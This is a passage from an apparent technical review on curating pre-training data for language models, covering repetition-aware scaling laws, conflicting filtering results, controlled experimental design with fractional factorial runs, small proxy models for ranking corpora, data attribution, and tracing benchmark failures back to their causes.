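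Even good text becomes less useful as a model trains on it repeatedly. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that the standard formulas for predicting loss assume every token is new, so they overestimate the benefit of repeated text. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared two 850-million-parameter models, one trained on the top 5% of web pages about 16 times and the other about 10 times. They performed similarly at first, but the model with more repetition ended up worse.

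The team built a formula that takes both quality and repetition into account. It sorts pages into bands by quality score and adds up the useful information the model gains from each band:

information = Σ f·M·log K·(1 − e^(−λR/log K))

M is the number of distinct tokens drawn from a band, f is the information per token, R is the number of passes, and K is the length of the run. The constant λ, which depends on model size, sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The predicted loss falls as the total rises. The team fitted the formula to models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, then used it to predict the loss of models of up to 7 billion, with an average error of 0.15%.

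For a 2.5-billion-parameter model, the formula recommended taking 50% of the training tokens from the top 5% of pages, 49% from the next 15%, and only 1% from the next 20%. If the corpus has as many tokens as the training run uses, as in most of the team's experiments, this means about ten passes over the best pages and three over the next best. The recommended mixture beat four mixtures that the team had sampled at random.

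### Which results conflict

Fang and colleagues' conclusion seems to contradict Mohri and colleagues', but the experiments held different things fixed.

| Experiment | Model size | Less filtered text | More filtered text | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 12.6B | 252B tokens, one pass | 25B tokens, ten passes | More filtered |
| Aynetdinov and colleagues | 350M | 100B tokens, one pass | 28B tokens, 3.6 passes | More filtered |
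| Mohri and colleagues | 1B | 10B tokens, ten or more passes | 1.3B tokens, best result for any number of passes | Less filtered |

Filtering won when the developer had a fixed amount of training and enough unfiltered text to fill it. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports a similar result, with models trained on 172 billion tokens of filtered web text beating models trained on a random sample. Filtering lost when the supply of text was fixed and training could continue for as long as it helped. Ten passes over the raw 10-billion-token pool take as much training as about 77 passes over its filtered version, but Fang and colleagues repeated their filtered text only ten times. They expected heavy repetition to lose when text is much scarcer than compute, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important when compute is scarce. Mizrahi and colleagues' finding that looser selection works better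 with larger training budgets is consistent with both expectations.

The experiments also started from different text. Fang and colleagues' looser dataset had already been filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, so they tested whether a quality classifier is worth adding, not whether raw web pages are useful. Duplicates make it harder to apply either result to a full-sized corpus. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of the dataset when the DCLM-Baseline method was run on a small part of Common Crawl, and 83% when it was run on 20 times as much. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated from small samples with few duplicates, so the full 240 trillion tokens contain less new text than their extrapolation assumes.

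A more serious disagreement is over whether correcting a gap gives a lasting gain. Raw Common Crawl differs greatly from FineWeb-Edu's educational pages, and under Wang and colleagues' account, a filter that narrows such a gap could bring advancement. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, however, large models trained on unfiltered data eventually predicted those pages better than models trained on filtered data.

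Model capacity may explain the difference. In Wang and colleagues' theory, a simple model has to compromise between kinds of text, so the weight given to each kind determines which it fits best. A model large enough to learn every kind separately doesn't have to compromise, so removing text only takes away information. This also fits Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering out medicine has a greater effect on larger models. If this is right, gains are most likely to last in large models when they come from adding information the corpus lacks or removing text that gives wrong answers to the questions that matter. Gains from favoring one kind of accurate text over another should shrink as models grow, as TANDEM's did between 160 million and 1.1 billion parameters.

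It is still unclear whether the gains from curation last for a narrow target such as chemistry questions. Mohri and colleagues measured loss mainly on broad collections of text, and Wang and colleagues' runs were too short to show whether a large model would catch up. A decisive experiment would be to train large models on the same corpus, with and without selection for chemistry, until both stopped improving, and then compare their answers to new chemistry questions.

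## Testing a data change and finding its side effects

Many of the results so far were hard to interpret because the models being compared differed in more than their data. To find out whether curation or added data works better, a developer has to design the test so that only the data can explain the result.

### What to hold equal

Suppose the chemistry developer plans to train on 1 trillion tokens. One model will train on pages selected from the existing corpus, and the other on the existing corpus plus ChemPile. If ChemPile's 76.7 billion tokens are added to the trillion, the second model trains on almost 8% more tokens, and that alone could raise its scores. Ma and colleagues' comparison of models with and without code had this problem.

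Training on the same number of tokens doesn't guarantee equal compute, because scoring or rewriting a corpus takes compute too. Yu and Xiong accounted for this by training their baseline for longer. A small dataset may also do badly only because the model went through it too many times, so each method should get the number of passes that works best for it within the same budget.

The compute used to choose the data is easy to overlook. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) describe a family of open Japanese models in *LLM-jp-4*. They chose the first data mixture by training 13 models with 7.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens each. They chose later changes by training a slightly larger model eight times, on about 210 billion tokens each time. These experiments used about 6.9 trillion tokens in total, compared with 10.5 trillion for pre-training each of the two final models. A team using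 a method that needs no search could spend that compute on a longer training run.

The models should also be at the same point in the learning-rate schedule. LLM-jp-4's scores rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall near the end of pre-training. To get comparable scores earlier in the run, the team copied the model at several points and trained each copy while lowering its learning rate to zero, as the main run continued.

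Even with all this held equal, two runs on the same data give different scores, because each starts from random parameters and sees the text in a random order. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models three times on each of 25 corpora. For some corpora, the standard deviation between runs was as high as 2 points on most tasks. At that level, the difference between two datasets has a standard error of 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points with one run on each, and 2 × √(2/3) ≈ 1.6 points with three. Several of the differences in earlier sections are smaller than that, though an average over many benchmarks is less noisy than a single score.

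### What to measure besides the target

Besides measuring the target score, the developer needs to test the model on benchmarks that played no part in choosing the data. On one corpus, BETR raised scores on its target benchmarks without improving 39 others. Reporting loss separately for each other kind of text can reveal damage that an average hides, and so can counting the answers that went from right to wrong, as Harmon and colleagues did.

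People rarely use a model before it has been fine-tuned, so the developer should repeat these tests after fine-tuning. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) measured how well scores before fine-tuning predict scores after it. They pre-trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and curated sources, then fine-tuned all of them on the same set of instructions. For each of 20 benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the nine scores before fine-tuning and the nine after it.

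The correlation between the mixtures' scores before and after fine-tuning averaged 0.49 for the small models and 0.59 for the larger ones. It was higher for science and common sense than for tests of fine distinctions in meaning. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it was below 0.3 at both sizes. On WinoGrande, the pronoun test, it was −0.31 for the small models, so mixtures that scored better before fine-tuning tended to score worse afterwards. These figures are rough, because with nine mixtures a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. A low correlation may also just mean that the mixtures hardly differed on that test. The study did not include reinforcement learning, which changes current models a great deal.

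Side effects can also depend on model size. In Fan and colleagues' small models, a mixture that improved one benchmark often worsened others of the same kind, while in the larger models such benchmarks tended to improve together. Other side effects can get worse as models grow, as did the loss of common sense from full rewriting.

### Five changes in eight runs

The LLM-jp-4 team wanted to improve mathematics and code partway through pre-training without harming other abilities. They considered five changes to the corpus:

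1. Replace the code collection The Stack with its larger second version.
2. Use less English web text, by halving the weight of the most educational pages and dropping those in the middle band. (The team had already excluded the least educational pages.)
3. Add 67.4 billion tokens of English mathematics text.
4. Add a collection of matching Japanese and English sentences.
5. Add text from Japanese PDF files.

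Testing every combination of the five changes would take 2⁵ = 32 runs. Testing one change at a time would take six, including a run with no changes, but the estimate of each change's effect would depend on only two runs. Liu and colleagues instead used a fractional factorial design, which tests several changes at once in a chosen subset of the combinations. The table shows one standard choice of eight combinations.

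| Run | New code | Less web text | Mathematics | Parallel text | PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To estimate the effect of the mathematics text, the team would subtract the average score of runs 1 to 4 from that of runs 5 to 8. Each of the other four changes is present in two runs of each group, so its effect cancels out. The same is true of every change, so all eight runs contribute to all five estimates. The standard error is half what it would be if the team tested one change at a time.

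The cancelling works only if each change has the same effect whether or not the others are made. Suppose that the new code and the web reduction add 1 point together but nothing separately, and that the parallel text has no effect. Runs 4 and 8 then score 1 point higher than the rest. Both include parallel text, so the four runs with it average half a point higher than the four without it, and the parallel text wrongly appears to have caused the gain.

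This happens because the parallel text is present exactly when the team has made both of the first two changes or neither. Its column therefore matches the pattern that would reveal an interaction between those changes, and no analysis of these eight runs can separate the effect of the parallel text from that interaction. Statisticians call this aliasing. Sixteen well-chosen runs could have separated the five effects from all ten pairwise interactions, assuming that larger combinations have no extra effects.

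Liu and colleagues accepted aliasing because they expected only small interactions between five such different datasets. That expectation is doubtful for code and mathematics, which affected each other in several of the experiments described earlier. The team's eight-run design also included the run with all five changes, and an eight-run design of this type that includes that run cannot include the unchanged corpus. The team could therefore compare the original mixture with the new ones only indirectly, through the estimated effects.

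Each run started from the 8-billion-parameter model after 3.8 trillion tokens of training and continued for about 210 billion more. The resulting models were tested on two broad sets of benchmarks, Swallow and llm-jp-eval, with scores from 0 to 1.

| Change | Effect on Swallow | p-value | Effect on llm-jp-eval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New code | −0.0004 | 0.803 | +0.0041 | 0.193 |
| Less web text | +0.0004 | 0.769 | +0.0040 | 0.199 |
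| Mathematics | +0.0079 | 0.025 | +0.0030 | 0.289 |
| Parallel text | +0.0014 | 0.398 | +0.0004 | 0.862 |
| PDFs | +0.0004 | 0.765 | +0.0020 | 0.452 |

Only the mathematics text met the team's standard for a meaningful improvement, and only on Swallow. Its coefficient there implies a gain of 0.8 points out of 100, or twice that if the team followed the common convention of defining a coefficient as half the difference between the groups. The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because even if none of the changes had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one of the ten estimates would meet the standard.

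The experiment was also too small to rule out side effects. The analysis estimates an overall average and five effects from only eight scores, which leaves little information for estimating the noise. The published p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.0055 for each Swallow coefficient and 0.009 for each llm-jp-eval coefficient. Liu and colleagues report no clear harm to general abilities, but the experiment could easily have missed a loss of half a point.

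The team added the mathematics text and the new code, but not the other three changes. The new code had no clear effect on average, but the team saw relatively large gains on MMLU and programming tasks and smaller ones on general questions. They chose it partly because recent evaluations put more emphasis on knowledge, reasoning and coding. The run with all five changes had the highest average score, but the separate estimates gave little reason to keep the other three.

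Of the five changes, only the web reduction simply reworked text already in the corpus, and its effect was unclear. The best result came from an added dataset, but a language model had made it by rewriting mathematical pages from Common Crawl. The experiment is therefore better evidence that more mathematics text helps than that adding data works better than curating it.

### How often small models pick the right data

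Most developers don't have the compute to test each change on an 8-billion-parameter model, so they use smaller proxy models, as in the mixture searches described earlier. This assumes that small models rank datasets in the same order as large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry, 2025) found that the predictions of small and large models generally correlate well across training datasets.

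Magnusson and colleagues measured how often experiments on small models identify the better training corpus for a larger model. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, including C4, DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu, and versions of Dolma without code or mathematics. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether results from a small model correctly predicted which corpus produced the 1-billion-parameter model with the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

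Comparing models with 150 million parameters gave the correct choice for about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and used about 2% as much compute as the large model. Eight methods that fit a curve to models of several sizes and extrapolated it were also tested, but none made better decisions for the same compute.

Experiments with tiny models were enough to predict the best data for ARC-Easy, while HellaSwag required far more compute. Prediction is difficult partly because small models fail most hard questions whatever data they are trained on. Magnusson and colleagues therefore measured the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer, even when it gave a wrong answer a higher probability. With this measure, experiments using 0.01% of the target compute correctly predicted which data would be better for the large model more than 80% of the time on MMLU,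 ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests. On two mathematics tests, predictions of which data would make the large model more accurate stayed close to chance. This is a serious gap because so many data changes aim to improve mathematics.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, improved on this by having each small model read worked answers written by a stronger one. At each position t, they checked whether the next token in the answer was among the small model's five most likely predictions, and took a weighted average:

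score = Σ wₜ·mₜ / Σ wₜ

Here mₜ is 1 if the token was among the five and 0 if not, and wₜ is larger for common tokens. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict tokens in a written solution, so the score separates corpora well before benchmark accuracy does. Using models with 4 million parameters and about 1/100,000 of the target compute, the score correctly ranked more than 85% of the corpus pairs in DataDecide. Matching that result with benchmark accuracy took roughly 10,000 times as much compute.

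That figure is probably optimistic, because the team picked the best of 80 such scores after seeing the results. They also tested data selection only for multiple-choice benchmarks, not for hard reasoning. Both studies ranked corpora mainly by an average over ten benchmarks, so a corpus that is correctly ranked higher could still do much worse on one of them.

### What changes the ranking

Researchers usually train every proxy model with the same settings to make the comparison fair. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue for comparing the lowest loss each dataset gives at its own best settings instead, because developers will later tune the settings for whichever dataset they choose. When Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a version with stricter removal of repetitive text, DCLM did better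 at one common learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one.

A single training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the change in validation loss is approximately:

change = −η·a + ½·η²·h

The number a measures how well a step that lowers the training loss also lowers the validation loss, and h measures how much the curvature of the loss reduces that benefit. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and h = 10, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and h = 4. At a step size of η = 0.01, the validation loss falls by 0.0095 with A and 0.0078 with B, so A is better. At η = 0.1, it falls by 0.05 with A and 0.06 with B, so B is better.

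Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the large models separately for each. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at ordinary learning rates, but at very low rates it was above 0.92 for all three types of small model. They also proved that the order is preserved in a simplified type of network if the network is wide enough.

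A very low learning rate is less useful for comparing curation with a small added dataset, because these experiments never repeated any text and repetition alone can change the ranking. Wang and Kanamori tested whether the best number of passes for an 80-million-parameter model also suited a 520-million-parameter one. Compared with the best number they tested for the larger model, it raised loss by 1.2 bits per token on medical text and 3.6 on legal text. The larger model's best number was not among the small model's top three. It was on a shortlist they based on several small models, and using this shortlist would take about 66% less compute than testing all seven options at the larger size.

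Limited capacity is harder to correct for, since the results from Mohri and colleagues' smallest model did not suggest that unfiltered text would work better for larger ones. A developer should therefore compare proxy models of several sizes and check whether the difference between datasets grows or shrinks with size. Before starting, the developer can use the Δ measure to help check whether there is a gap for curation to close.

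### Tracing an ability to its training text

Proxy runs compare datasets that someone has already thought of. Data attribution instead tries to find which training text supports an ability, which might suggest new ways to choose data. The effect of removing a document z is:

effect = f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

Here f is a test score, θ is the model trained on all the data, and θ₋z is the model trained on everything except document z. Retraining once for every document is impractical, so attribution methods estimate the effect, usually from how training on each document would change the model's parameters.

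A document that helped a model earlier may not be worth training on again, because the model may already know what it teaches. Meanwhile, a document that was too advanced before may have become useful. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) therefore argue against simply giving more weight to the most influential documents. They want researchers to work out what those documents have in common, such as a way of explaining or a level of detail, and use it to build a filter for new text that takes little compute to run.

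In IF-Guide, a 2025 study of toxic language, removing the 10% of documents that seemed most responsible for toxicity reduced it by 10% at most. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. The scores used to choose documents had confused toxic passages with common words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and suppressed only about 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 with little loss of fluency. As with Rathi and Radford's medical filter, targeting individual tokens did less damage than targeting whole documents.

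Attribution takes a lot of compute, so Matlin and colleagues propose testing whether it beats less demanding methods when both get the same total compute. Researchers would use attribution on one corpus to find a useful property, build a filter from it, and apply the filter to a second corpus. For example, if finding the property takes as much compute as training on 3 billion tokens, and an ordinary quality classifier takes as much as 0.5 billion, then a model trained on 10 billion tokens chosen by the attribution filter would be compared with one trained on 12.5 billion chosen by the classifier. The attribution filter wins only if its model does better on new tests of the target ability, no other benchmark falls by more than about 0.5 points, and perplexity rises by no more than 1%. If the filter fails for two different abilities, Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted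 at that scale.

This is a demanding standard, and nobody has yet run the test. It may be too strict to count all the resources used to discover a filter against a single training run, since developers could reuse the filter many times. The limit on side effects also looks hard to check. The proposal requires at least three runs per method, but with the noise that Magnusson and colleagues found on some tasks, the standard error of the comparison would be about three times the permitted 0.5-point drop.

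### Working back from a failed test

A side effect that appears after a data change may not be caused by the data. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a case at Baidu in which continued pre-training improved nearly every benchmark score but cut the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by 47%. The new data appeared to have damaged the model's reasoning.

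To find the cause, they grouped test questions by the knowledge required, the type of task, the operations involved, and the form of the answer. The failures were related to the form of the answer. The model often gave the right answer but kept writing, so the scoring software marked it wrong. The training code had stopped teaching the model to predict the token that marks the end of a text, a problem that adding reasoning text would not have addressed. Fixing the code raised the score from 25.1 to 66.4, well above where it had started, with no change to the data.

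In a second case, the same method did point to the data. The model was failing competition mathematics problems that required particular combinations of operations, such as counting while keeping track of constraints. Li and colleagues drew more synthetic training examples with those combinations, keeping the total number of examples fixed. They then gave the model 128 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. It solved eight problems at least once in each year's competition, up from two for 2025 and none for 2026. Its general abilities barely changed.

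To measure how much the diagnosis contributed, a developer would need to train another model on the same number of examples drawn at random from the same pool. Li and colleagues also developed labels for features of ordinary text, such as its structure and the operations it demonstrates, so that a developer could match a weakness to pages already in the corpus. But the first case required no change to the data and the second used synthetic examples, so neither tested whether reweighting ordinary text can repair a weakness found this way.
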